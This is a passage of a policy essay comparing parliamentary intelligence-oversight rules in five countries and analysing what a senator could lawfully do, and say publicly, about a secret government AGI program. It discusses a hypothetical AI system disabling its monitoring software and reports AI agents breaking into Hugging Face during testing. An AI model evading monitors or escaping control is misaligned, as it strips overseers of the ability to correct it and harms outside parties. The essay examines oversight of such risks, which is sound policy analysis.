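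The next annual report, with no election to delay it, took about ten weeks and reached Parliament on June 8, 2026. NSICOP's announcement, *2025 Annual Report of the National Security and Intelligence Commitee of Parliamentarians* (2026), gives the delivery date as March 30, 2025, but this must be an error for 2026, because the report covers all of 2025.

### Canadian members gave up their immunity

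In Canada, as in Britain and the United States, legislators can normally say what they like in Parliament without legal consequences. This protection is part of parliamentary privilege, the set of rights that legislators need to do their work. Section 12 of the Canadian act removes it for current and former NSICOP members who disclose what they learned there. If a member reveals a secret in a speech to the House of Commons, prosecutors may use the speech as evidence, according to the text published by the Government of Canada. The most serious disclosures are punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

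Ryan Alford, a law professor, challenged Section 12, arguing that privilege has constitutional status and so Parliament could not limit it by an ordinary law. The first judge agreed with him, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal for Ontario unanimously reversed the decision, as the law firm BLG (2026) recounts. The Supreme Court upheld Section 12 on May 1, 2026, with one of nine judges dissenting.

Justice Malcolm Rowe wrote for the majority that the constitution itself lets Parliament define its privileges, as long as Parliament does not undermine its own role as a legislature. According to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), he considered Section 12 a narrow limit. It applies only to people who choose to join the committee and only to confidential information they obtain through it.

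Rowe's point about choice is strong, since members know the terms before they accept a seat. But section 12 restricts more than it appears to, because NSICOP members are often the only legislators outside the government who know the secrets in question. Other members of Parliament keep their full freedom of speech but have little to reveal.

Britain never passed such a law. Its Bill of Rights of 1689 still protects what members say in parliamentary proceedings, and the 2013 act made no exception for the Intelligence and Security Committee. This protection was seriously tested in 1938, when the attorney general warned Duncan Sandys, a Conservative member, that he could be prosecuted if he did not explain where he had got secret figures on anti-aircraft guns for a parliamentary question. A select committee concluded the next year that the Official Secrets Acts did not apply to disclosures in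 Parliament.

### Canada's unnamed parliamentarians

On June 3, 2024, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) reported that some members of Parliament had been "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign states' interference efforts. The published version named nobody, so the public did not know which members stood accused, and an election was possible within a few months.

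NSICOP members would have risked prosecution by supplying the names. Several party leaders read the full report and gave conflicting descriptions of it. Elizabeth May of the Green Party said she was relieved and had found no list of disloyal colleagues. Jagmeet Singh of the New Democratic Party said he was more alarmed than before and that some members had knowingly helped foreign governments. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, refused the clearance he needed to read the report, because he thought the secrecy rules would stop him from criticizing the government.

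Voters could not tell whether May or Singh had described the evidence better. The dispute went to Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge already leading a public inquiry into foreign interference. In January 2025 she reported that some conduct was concerning but that she had seen no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament. She also found parts of NSICOP's account less clear-cut than the committee had made them sound.

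Her findings support withholding the names, because people who had done nothing criminal might have lost their careers. They also weigh against publishing an accusation in such general terms. The accusation cast suspicion on every member of Parliament for more than seven months, and its writers could not explain it.

### Germany publishes judgments, and the Netherlands uses experts

Germany's Parliamentary Control Panel consists of members of the Bundestag, the lower house, who must keep what they learn secret even after they leave. The main exception, in Section 10 of the Control Panel Act, allows the panel to publicly assess a particular event if two-thirds of the members present agree beforehand. Any member may then publish a dissent. If the panel needs to describe facts to explain its assessment, it must still take account of the need for secrecy.

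The government cannot veto the assessment, but under the two-thirds rule the governing parties can usually block it if they vote together, because they normally hold more than a third of the seats. By comparison, a bare majority of the Senate or House Intelligence Committee can start the American procedure.

The panel sometimes criticizes the government's services. In 2016 it published an assessment of the foreign intelligence service's spying on friendly countries, including members of the European Union and NATO, and found that some of it had gone beyond what was justified. The assessment did not include a full list of the targets, so readers had to trust the panel's judgment, though members could dissent, which would give readers some warning of disagreement about the evidence.

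Germany's constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in the Bundestag or its committees, except for defamatory insults. A panel member who revealed a secret in a speech would break her duty of secrecy but would probably have the same protection from prosecution as an American senator.

A committee of party leaders in the Dutch parliament receives secret briefings on intelligence, but most of the detailed public findings come from the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services, whose members are independent experts, mostly lawyers. The Review Committee examines whether the services have obeyed the law. Under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, its reports are public except for secrets such as sources and methods, which go in a classified annex. The responsible minister can comment on a draft and has six weeks to send the finished report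 to parliament with a reply.

The experts can read the files for months, so they are less likely than busy legislators to misunderstand them. The Dutch committee's complaints department can also order the services to destroy data, which no committee of Congress can do. In 2022 it ordered them to destroy five large collections, and most of the data was about people who were not under suspicion. But a body that checks legality is less useful when a secret program is lawful but unwise. Voters also cannot remove its members for staying silent.

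### Who has the last word

| | Who decides | Grounds for secrecy | Deadline | Override | Immunity for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The committee, or the full chamber if the president objects | The president must certify that the harm outweighs the public interest | Five days for the president, but some later steps have none | The chamber can overrule the president | Yes, in floor speeches and hearings |
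| Britain | The prime minister, after consulting the committee | Prejudice to the work of the agencies and related bodies | None | None for the committee's reports | Yes, in Parliament |
| Canada | The prime minister, after consulting the chair | Injury to security, defence or international relations, or legal privilege | 30 sitting days to put the report before Parliament | None | No, for anything learned on the committee |
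| Germany | Two-thirds of the panel members present | The need for secrecy limits the facts, not the judgment | None | None by the government | Yes, in the Bundestag and its committees |
| Netherlands | The expert committee | Sources, methods and similar secrets | Six weeks to send the report to parliament | The minister replies but does not rewrite the findings | Does not apply, because the experts are not legislators |

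The American rules allow the most disclosure, but neither chamber of Congress has ever used them to overrule a president, so the public has gained little directly from the power. The executive branch cleared the text of the Senate's torture findings before publication, much as happens with a British report.

### Does a veto mean less publication?

A veto reduces what the public can learn from a particular report, but it may not reduce publication overall. British and Canadian committees must report every year, and the Canadian prime minister must put even a heavily cut report before Parliament. A member of Congress who wants to disclose classified information has to win a series of votes. The public may therefore learn more in an ordinary year from routine reports subject to a veto than from a stronger power that legislators hardly ever use.

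The record gives little support to the stronger claim some defenders of the veto would make, that it leads to more publication because officials who can control the text will share more with the committee. May's government refused access to its officers even though her veto was secure, while the Senate's torture inquiry got extensive, if incomplete, access to CIA records without such a veto. Five countries are also too few to separate the effect of a veto from differences in party discipline, court rulings and leaders' personalities.

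The veto matters most when the findings are urgent or embarrass the prime minister, who then has a personal interest in the decision and may gain as much from delay as from refusal. Britain could keep the veto but remove much of this danger by setting a short deadline for his answer and letting an outgoing committee publish a report he has already cleared. Canada would need its deadline to keep running through an election. For the most disputed papers, either country could let someone other than the prime minister decide, as Britain did in 2026.

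## What could a legislator lawfully do about a dangerous secret AGI program?

The US government has not publicly confirmed any classified program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But the military already uses commercial AI in secret work, and several advisers have urged the government to pursue AGI itself. A senator who learned that such a program was dangerous could lawfully do quite a lot about it, though Section 8 might not cover the program.

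### What the public knows in late 2026

Most of the evidence concerns the Pentagon's use of private companies' AI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely decline an instruction.

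Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Pentagon and Anthropic also fought publicly over the use of the company's AI in classified settings. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, but that designation no longer stands, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. Google and OpenAI agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose". This is good evidence that the military wants commercial AI for classified work, but it doesn't show that the government is secretly training something more powerful.

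In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". His task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and it will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, and that lawmakers had criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc".

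The government probably could not hide an AGI program completely. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, interviewed more than 100 specialists for the consulting firm Gladstone AI. Everyone they asked agreed that such a project would use too much energy to conceal from foreign adversaries. But a company could do secret government work in a data center that anyone can see from the road, and only a few officials and employees would know what it was training. The lack of confirmation that an AGI program exists is therefore stronger evidence against a vast new government facility than against a secret contract.

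### Proposals for a national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that the government would take over AGI development. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he wrote that "somewhere around 26/27" officials would begin asking whether the country needed an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. He expected this question to come up in "backroom Congressional briefings" as well as at the Pentagon.

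That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, made the idea the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX rating", its highest purchasing priority. In the recommendation, the commission did not say whether the program should be secret or who should check that it was safe.

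The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) proposed government "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan 2026) would have the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure" AGI project, including its location and chain of command. Proposing to study whether to start such a project suggests that Harrigan did not know of an existing one, though a member who did know could not have said so.

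A national AGI project would not have to be secret. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, contrasts the Manhattan Project with the Apollo moon program. Each cost about 0.4 percent of the country's economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, but the Manhattan Project was classified and military-led. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) warned that nuclear analogies were steering AI policy off course. A senator worried about an Apollo-style program could question its managers at a public hearing.

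### A closed briefing in February 2027

Suppose that in February 2027 a senator attends a closed briefing on a government AI program. She learns that the system has already evaded its safeguards, for instance by disabling the software that monitors it, and that the program is about to train a much larger version. Officials assure her that they have fixed the fault.

The senator should first find out what happened. Testers try to make AI systems break their rules, so an evasion during a test may mean that the testing worked. An evasion that nobody had planned for would be much more alarming. Program managers may not be her best source. Dozens of people in government and at AI companies told Harris and Harris that some developers used policy staff to filter what officials learned. She could ask her committee's chair to call in the researchers.

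A senator who learned about the program as a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee can request a vote under Section 8 on making the information public. If she learned about it on the Armed Services Committee, or on the Energy Committee because a national laboratory runs the program, Section 8 does not apply and her committee has no similar power to publish.

An AGI program could easily fall outside the Intelligence Committee's jurisdiction. Agencies must tell that committee about intelligence activities, but building a general-purpose AI system for the Pentagon may not count as one. Harrigan's amendment would send the Pentagon's annual AGI reports, including their classified annex, to the Armed Services Committees. Congress could therefore require regular reports on AGI without informing the Intelligence Committee, which has the procedure for disclosing classified information. A program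 directed by Clayton would more naturally fall under the Intelligence Committee.

The senator could ask a member of the Intelligence Committee to obtain the information from the agency. She might also pass it to the committee herself. The committee could then claim that, under Section 8, the president had no right to object because the executive branch had not submitted the information. The wording supports that reading, but a president would surely dispute it. Sharing one committee's secrets with another without permission might also break the Senate's rules.

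If this is a special access program, the Pentagon may have briefed only a few committee leaders on the most sensitive details, so a more junior senator probably wouldn't know them. A senator who was briefed may be unable to consult colleagues or a technical adviser, though most senators would need an adviser on this subject. She can ask the secretary of defense to give a cleared expert access, but he can refuse.

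**Is the information secret by statute, or only classified?** An ordinary report of a safeguard failure would not be Restricted Data, which is secret by statute, but a report describing how the system had helped to design a warhead might be. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon consider adopting the Energy Department's practices for handling Restricted Data, but adopting them would not make AI research secret by statute. Congress would have to pass a law for that, and the law would make a later vote to disclose harder to defend.

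Disclosure could also expose a contractor's trade secrets. Read literally, Section 8 lets the committee publish a company's unclassified secrets after its own vote, because it covers "any information" the committee holds but lets the president object only to classified information. The company might then sue whoever distributed the secrets, though probably not the members who voted. The legislator can probably avoid this problem if she discloses only that a safeguard failed, which is unlikely to be a trade secret. How the system was built may well be one.

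**Does she have the votes?** According to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 54 Senate seats, with two races undecided, and control of both chambers from January. If the senator is a Democrat, a fellow Democrat will probably chair the Intelligence Committee. But their party would have a majority of only one there, so a single Democratic defector could defeat her motion if every Republican opposed it.

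In the full Senate, 54 Democrats could lose three of their own votes and still overrule President Trump without any Republicans. They might not stay that united. In 2014 a Democratic committee majority avoided a Section 8 vote on the torture report, even though the abuses it alleged had already ended. Senators would probably be more nervous about disclosing a current program that the president said was keeping the country ahead of China.

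### Can the Senate act fast enough?

The Section 8 procedure could take from one week to eight or more, and AI can change noticeably in eight weeks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, using tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time.

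At those rates, the tasks would lengthen by 35 to 55 percent during an eight-week procedure and by about 5 percent during a one-week procedure. These are trends across the industry. A single program would advance more unevenly, jumping whenever it finished training a new system. If the training run in the hypothetical took six weeks, the new system might be working before the Senate finished debating the old one.

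An AI's sudden escape could be over before the committee met. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted three days, and OpenAI took another week to find that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Proposals for managing an AGI project from inside involve much shorter deadlines. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would let any technical employee immediately halt a training run. The employee might have to justify the halt to internal reviewers within an hour, and news of a credible threat would reach the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. She models urgent reports on CRITIC, a government system for warning the president of imminent threats. The State Department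 practices using it in under ten minutes.

Section 8 is therefore a poor way to stop a program in an emergency. It is better suited to a question that will stay open for months, such as whether the government should keep building larger systems when it cannot reliably control the present one. Even then, officials will probably answer that the senator's information is out of date.

### What else she could do

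She has several other options, and she could try more than one at once.

| Route | Whose help she needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private letter to the president or the program's head | Nobody's | He ignores it, as Cheney seems to have ignored Rockefeller's |
| Closed hearing with the researchers | The committee chair's | Witnesses fear for their jobs and say little |
| Request for an inspector general's review | The inspector general's | The program moves on before the review ends |
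| Limit on the program's funding | Both chambers' and normally the president's | Colleagues must vote without knowing all the reasons, and the president may veto the bill |
| Closed session of the Senate | One other senator's | More people know the secret, so a leak is more likely |
| Request for declassification | The executive branch's | Officials refuse or never answer |
| Section 8 vote | A majority of the Intelligence Committee, and of the Senate if the president objects | A defeat strengthens the president's position |
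| Public warning that leaves out the secret | Nobody's | Voters cannot judge it, and reporters may uncover more than she intended |
| Floor speech that reveals the program | Nobody's, unless colleagues force a closed session | Censure or expulsion, lost access, and a mistake that she cannot take back |

The table leaves out giving the secret to a reporter, because she could be prosecuted for that.

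A legislator's best tool is probably Congress's control of funding, because Congress can use it to stop a program, while publication only informs people who might then demand a stop. A national AGI project would be expensive enough to need Congress's continued support. But the multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended would weaken this control, since they would commit the government beyond the current year's budget and might make cancellation costly. Before approving such contracts, senators could require, for instance, that payments stop if the contractor fails to report an evasion.

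A closed session is a reasonable next step if her committee's chair refuses to act. It would let her tell all her colleagues why she wanted to cut the funding. The floor speech makes sense only when the danger is grave and near and she has good reason to think the other routes have failed. Before giving it, she should also check her understanding with someone who knows the system, to avoid a mistake like Representative Khanna's with the Epstein files.

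### How writers on secret projects would involve Congress

Harris and Harris want a superintelligence project to be answerable to elected representatives, as the armed forces are to civilian leaders. They would give its overseers constant, direct access to the researchers, protect whistleblowers and impose a duty to report problems. But they also think that security requires a small group to control the project and keep important information closely held. They leave the project's designers to work out how to maintain democratic accountability, which is the hardest part because each additional overseer adds a little to the risk of a leak.

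Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power to approve or stop major steps. Before the project trained a new system or gave an existing one more access, its staff would have to present evidence that this was safe, and the board could approve it only by a supermajority. Such a board could understand the evidence better and act faster than the Senate. However, her list of who would receive reports of dangerous capabilities includes the board, selected executive officials, and the project's audit and risk teams, but not Congress, so legislators might not hear about a bad decision by the board.

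Both reports rely on insiders to speak up, and the senator in the hypothetical may well have gotten her information from one. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that contractors have legal protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that the danger from an AI system may be hard to prove in advance. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This change would help Congress more than another annual report would, because managers choose what goes into an annual report.

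As a simpler reform, Congress could require any government AGI program, whichever agency runs it, to report unplanned safeguard failures to both intelligence committees within a few days. The information would then reach committees that have a procedure for publishing it.

### Would disclosure end cooperation?

A common objection is that officials will stop confiding in a Congress that publishes what they say. The objection is stronger for AI because the government depends on a few private companies for its knowledge of the most advanced systems. In a September 2026 accord with President Trump, the companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company whose confidential reports of failures were published might give evaluators less access or describe the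 next failure more vaguely. The senator's disclosure could help her win the current debate but leave her successors less informed.

The companies and the agencies would still depend on Congress, though. An agency that stopped reporting could lose its funding, and a contractor that wanted government work could hardly refuse every condition. The objection is also weak if officials hid the safeguard failure until someone told the senator, because then there was little cooperation to lose.

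Harris and Harris even think that visible oversight would help the United States, because other countries choosing sides in an AI race might trust an American project more if elected representatives could check it. They recommend as much transparency as possible. They probably did not have an unauthorized floor speech in mind, but their argument supports publishing oversight rules before a project begins. Companies would then know, before signing a contract, which failures they must report and which of those Congress might make public.

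## What should a public warning about such a program say, and what should it leave out?

A legislator who decides to warn the public about a dangerous AGI program should say that it exists, what went wrong, how soon the danger could grow and what she wants done about it. She should leave out how the system works and how it got around its safeguards. Voters don't need these technical details to object to the program, and the details would be most useful to a rival state or a thief. Leaving them out will be hard because people will want evidence for an alarming claim, and much of that evidence will be technical.

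### Which true facts are dangerous?

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". Of the many kinds he lists, data, idea and attention hazards matter most here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In an AI program, the most dangerous details are the training methods and the model weights (the numbers a system learns in training). Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy of the system.

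An idea hazard is a risk created by spreading a general idea, even without details. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it, as with the nuclear bomb. If news broke that one government had built AGI, every other government would know that it was achievable.

A speech can create an attention hazard even if every fact in it is already public. An adversary cannot explore every way to do harm, so a speech that singles out one AI capability as especially dangerous helps him choose. But Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

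Whether a warning should leave out a fact depends partly on whom the fact would harm. Bostrom points out that a criminal faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is, but the public is better off if they do. Similarly, news of a failed safeguard threatens the budget and reputation of the people who run the program, but that is no reason to keep it from voters.

Bostrom does not try to weigh these hazards against the benefits of information. Two disputes over nuclear secrets are more useful for that.

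### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, six days after the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb, newspapers carried an official account of how the government had built the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote the account. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, can think of "no other parallel situation in history".

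In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth wrote that citizens were ultimately responsible for the nation's policy and could act wisely "only if they are informed". He did not expect the average citizen to understand the bomb, so he wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain it to everyone else. In a passage reproduced by the University of Utah, the report describes the questions the bomb raised as political and social, not technical.

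General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and commissioned the report, also wanted to protect the project's secrets. Scientists could discuss anything in the published text, but in his foreword Groves threatened severe penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed more.

Smyth and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, agreed on criteria for what to print. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

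- Competent scientists already knew it or could work it out.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A group of 15 scientists could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The report therefore explained the basic physics but left out the design of the weapon itself and most of the chemistry and metallurgy.

It still helped the Soviet Union, which printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation in January 1946. Soviet scientists consulted the report when they ran into obstacles. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear program, later called its details "invaluable for any country launching into atomic work", because they showed which approaches could succeed.

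The censors also made the mistake of removing from the Princeton University Press edition a sentence about how the by-products of fission could interfere with a reactor. Anyone who compared the two American versions could see that the censors regretted publishing this fact. The Russian translation seemed to follow the Princeton edition, yet it included the missing sentence word for word.

Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the report "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Goldschmidt thought publishing it was wise on balance, because complete silence would have made people eager for information and led to worse leaks. The Soviet Union also had spies in the project, so it is hard to know how much time the report saved the Soviets.

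The criteria were weak because they tested facts one at a time. A rival's scientists might have been able to discover each fact themselves, but from the report they could also learn which facts had mattered. A legislator can avoid much of this danger because she only has to give people a reason to object, whereas Smyth was describing years of research.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, asked freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Representative Ronald Dellums, a California Democrat, agreed to send the Energy Department some questions about plutonium on Morland's behalf, and the department responded by classifying them.

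Morland had taken only five college courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. He spent six months visiting weapons plants, interviewing employees and reading, and worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. When his editors sent the department a draft in March 1979, the department called parts of the article Restricted Data and went to court to stop publication.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the government an injunction against publishing a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions,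 a mistake that nobody noticed for about a year.

Warren could find "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear weapons. Leaving out such details is sensible for most warnings, but his reasoning did not fully answer the magazine. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to prove that the government's secrecy did not work, and the best proof was that an amateur had found the secret. A legislator who claims that a safeguard failed has a similar problem, because a specialist could check her claim only by seeing details she should not publish.

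The injunction did not keep the information secret. Scientists at a government laboratory complained to a Senate subcommittee that the government's court papers had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have learned from public sources. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own design, and the government gave up its case. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in one word on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine published the article in its November issue.

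Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later classification decisions. That may overstate its importance, since it was one trial judge's preliminary ruling and no higher court reviewed its reasoning. Morland believed that his article contributed to a wave of antinuclear activism that helped close a weapons plant near Denver. If so, people probably objected to the plant for reasons that had little to do with the bomb's design.

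### What each fact is worth, and to whom

| What the warning could reveal | What the public could do with it | What a rival state or thief would gain | Include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program exists | Ask who approved it and demand oversight | Little if the rival can already see the data center, more if the work is hidden in a company's contract | Yes |
| Its scale | Judge its cost and how quickly it may advance | An estimate of how far behind it is and how much it must spend | Only roughly, with no figures for computers or power |
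| Its purpose | Decide whether the goal is worth the risk | A hint of military plans | In general terms |
| A safety failure | Understand the danger and press for a specific remedy | Evidence that the system is capable, and perhaps a clue to its weaknesses | Yes, but not how it happened |
| The methods | Very little, unless specialists check them | Months or years of saved work, and ways to defeat the safeguards | No, show them only to cleared experts |
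| The model weights | Nothing | A working copy without the cost of training it | Never, nor any clue to where they are or who guards them |

Scale is the hardest detail to decide how much to disclose. Voters can understand why the legislator is worried if she says that the next system will be "much larger". Giving the number of computer chips would tell most voters nothing more, but it would let a rival's engineers estimate what the system might be able to do.

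She also needs to judge the warning as a whole. In the Progressive case, the government argued that public facts could become dangerous when combined. A rough location, a starting date and a description of the contractor might each seem harmless but together identify the company, so a thief would know whose computers to attack.

Smyth's one-year limit would be too generous for AI. At the rates measured by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete grows seven- to seventeenfold in a year. A fact that saved a rival even a few months could be very valuable.

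### The argument for warning

In June 1945 a committee of scientists led by James Franck secretly advised the government not to use the atomic bomb to force Japan's surrender. They correctly predicted a nuclear arms race. The next month, 70 scientists working on the bomb signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking President Truman to give Japan the terms of surrender before using it. The petition never reached him. The public could not object because it learned about the bomb only after the government had used it.

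The main argument for a warning is that people who bear a risk should be able to object before it becomes irreversible. This assumes that the public bears the risk. An AI system that can't leave a few guarded computers may endanger little besides the program, but one that can leave may harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

The argument also depends on whether the public's representatives have already made the decision for it. Voters let officials keep many dangerous things secret, such as the positions of submarines, and few people think they are entitled to a say on each one. But representatives can consent on the public's behalf only if they know what they are consenting to. One member's case for going public is fairly weak if the full committees saw the evidence of a safety failure and approved the program anyway, and much stronger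 if officials told only four or eight leaders.

Warren's opinion cited the irreversibility of death to explain why a judge should stop publication. He wrote that a people can overthrow a dictator or repeal a bad law, but that when human life is at stake "such corrections [are] impossible". The same reasoning favors telling the public about a secret program when the program itself might kill people.

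A legislator also has good reason to reveal little at first, because she can add details later but can't make published ones secret again.

### Would a rival speed up?

The most serious objection to a warning is that a rival state would hear it and race to catch up. That would happen only if the warning told the rival something new and the rival could move faster.

Revealing that the program exists might not tell foreign adversaries anything new. As Harris and Harris reported, a large AGI project would be hard to hide from them, and American officials already say openly that they want to be first. A rival already spending all it can could also do little more in response.

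An announcement that AGI works could persuade a doubtful government to start its own program. A report that an AI system evaded its controls is less encouraging, though it still suggests that the system is capable. The objection that a warning could encourage other governments to start programs is therefore strong when the warning emphasizes what the system can do, and weaker when it describes only a failure.

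Bostrom also questions whether the country in the lead should always hurry. If secrets leak faster as the gap between two countries widens, a leader that speeds up may mainly help its rival advance faster too. It might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. On this view, a warning that delayed the American program would not necessarily help the rival. But it would if the American lead were small, and the legislator may not know how large that lead is.

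Disclosure could even slow a race, because governments can hardly agree to limit a program that one of them refuses to admit exists. The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging, because openness made it possible to propose an agreement, but the United States and the Soviet Union still had to trust each other enough to accept one. In 1946, when the bomb was no longer secret, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union vetoed a version of the plan at the United Nations.

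News of a safety failure might be a better basis for talks, since neither side benefits from a system that its makers can't control. But the rival might suspect a trick and demand inspections. A legislator cannot negotiate for the president, so she should treat an agreement as a possible benefit, not her main reason for speaking.

### Mistakes and false alarms

A legislator may also misunderstand the evidence. In the Progressive case, Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, told the court that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons and that its main concepts were not public. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, thought a competent physicist could work out those concepts from an encyclopedia article. After reading all the testimony, Judge Warren concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions". A senator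 who has attended one briefing is in a worse position to judge the evidence than Warren was.

A second opinion is valuable because it can prevent false warnings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that legislators receive 100 alarming briefings, and that officials have really lost control of the danger in ten of them. The legislators recognize nine of those ten, but are also wrongly alarmed by 27 of the other 90 (30 percent). If they warn the public each time they are alarmed, three-quarters of their warnings will be false. If expert advice cuts the mistaken alarms to 5 percent of those 90, they will give about nine correct warnings and four or five false ones.

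False alarms make people less likely to believe the next warning, even though that one may be true. This is a good reason to check the evidence first, but not to demand certainty. If the danger is great enough, a warning with a two-thirds chance of being right is well worth hearing, provided that the legislator asks for something modest, such as a delay.

### A sample warning

Consider again the senator in the closed briefing of February 2027. Suppose that she has asked cleared specialists to check the evidence and has decided to speak on the Senate floor. She could say:

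> The government is secretly developing a general-purpose AI system. Last year the system got around a safeguard that its operators depended on. This was not part of a test. Officials tell me they have fixed the fault, but I have read their evidence and it does not convince me. Two independent specialists who have read it share my doubts. The program plans to start training a much larger system within two months. I know of no immediate danger to the public, and nobody needs to take precautions today. I ask the president to postpone the training until independent experts have examined the failure and reported to both parties in Congress. My full account is in the Senate's security office, where other senators can read it. If the experts find that the fault is fixed, I will say so publicly. I will not explain how the system works or how it got around the safeguard, because that could help someone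 copy it.

This warning takes about a minute to read aloud. It gives the public a date, a request and someone to press, which most past cryptic warnings did not. She also repeats what officials told her, so listeners know there is another side. Her remark about precautions should prevent the kind of confusion that followed Mike Turner's 2024 statement.

The senator leaves out the name of the agency, the contractor, the location and the kind of safeguard that failed, and she uses plain language. Smyth later wrote in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that what to tell the public cannot be entirely separated from how to tell it. Bostrom warns that a vivid description can set off reactions that the same facts in dry prose would not. If the senator talked about a machine "escaping", she would get more attention, but she might cause a panic or find later that she had exaggerated.

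### What would make it credible?

Her promise to correct herself helps because people then know what would prove her wrong. Her written account also helps because colleagues can check it immediately, if the program's access rules allow, and the public can compare it with her speech if the government ever declassifies it.

Support from the other party would probably do the most to make the warning credible. After the Nunes and Schiff memos, voters have reason to suspect that a politician who describes secret evidence has chosen the parts that suit her side. That suspicion is much harder to sustain if a senator who normally supports the president reads the same evidence and repeats the warning.

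Experts could help with the wording as well as the evidence. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists urged the court to let the magazine and the government settle their dispute privately, and Warren offered them a panel of five mediators, but the two sides did not reach an agreement. Before she speaks, a legislator could similarly ask a few cleared specialists to mark any phrase that would help a rival. She should then rewrite the whole passage, because a visible gap would show readers where to look, as the missing sentence in the Smyth Report did.

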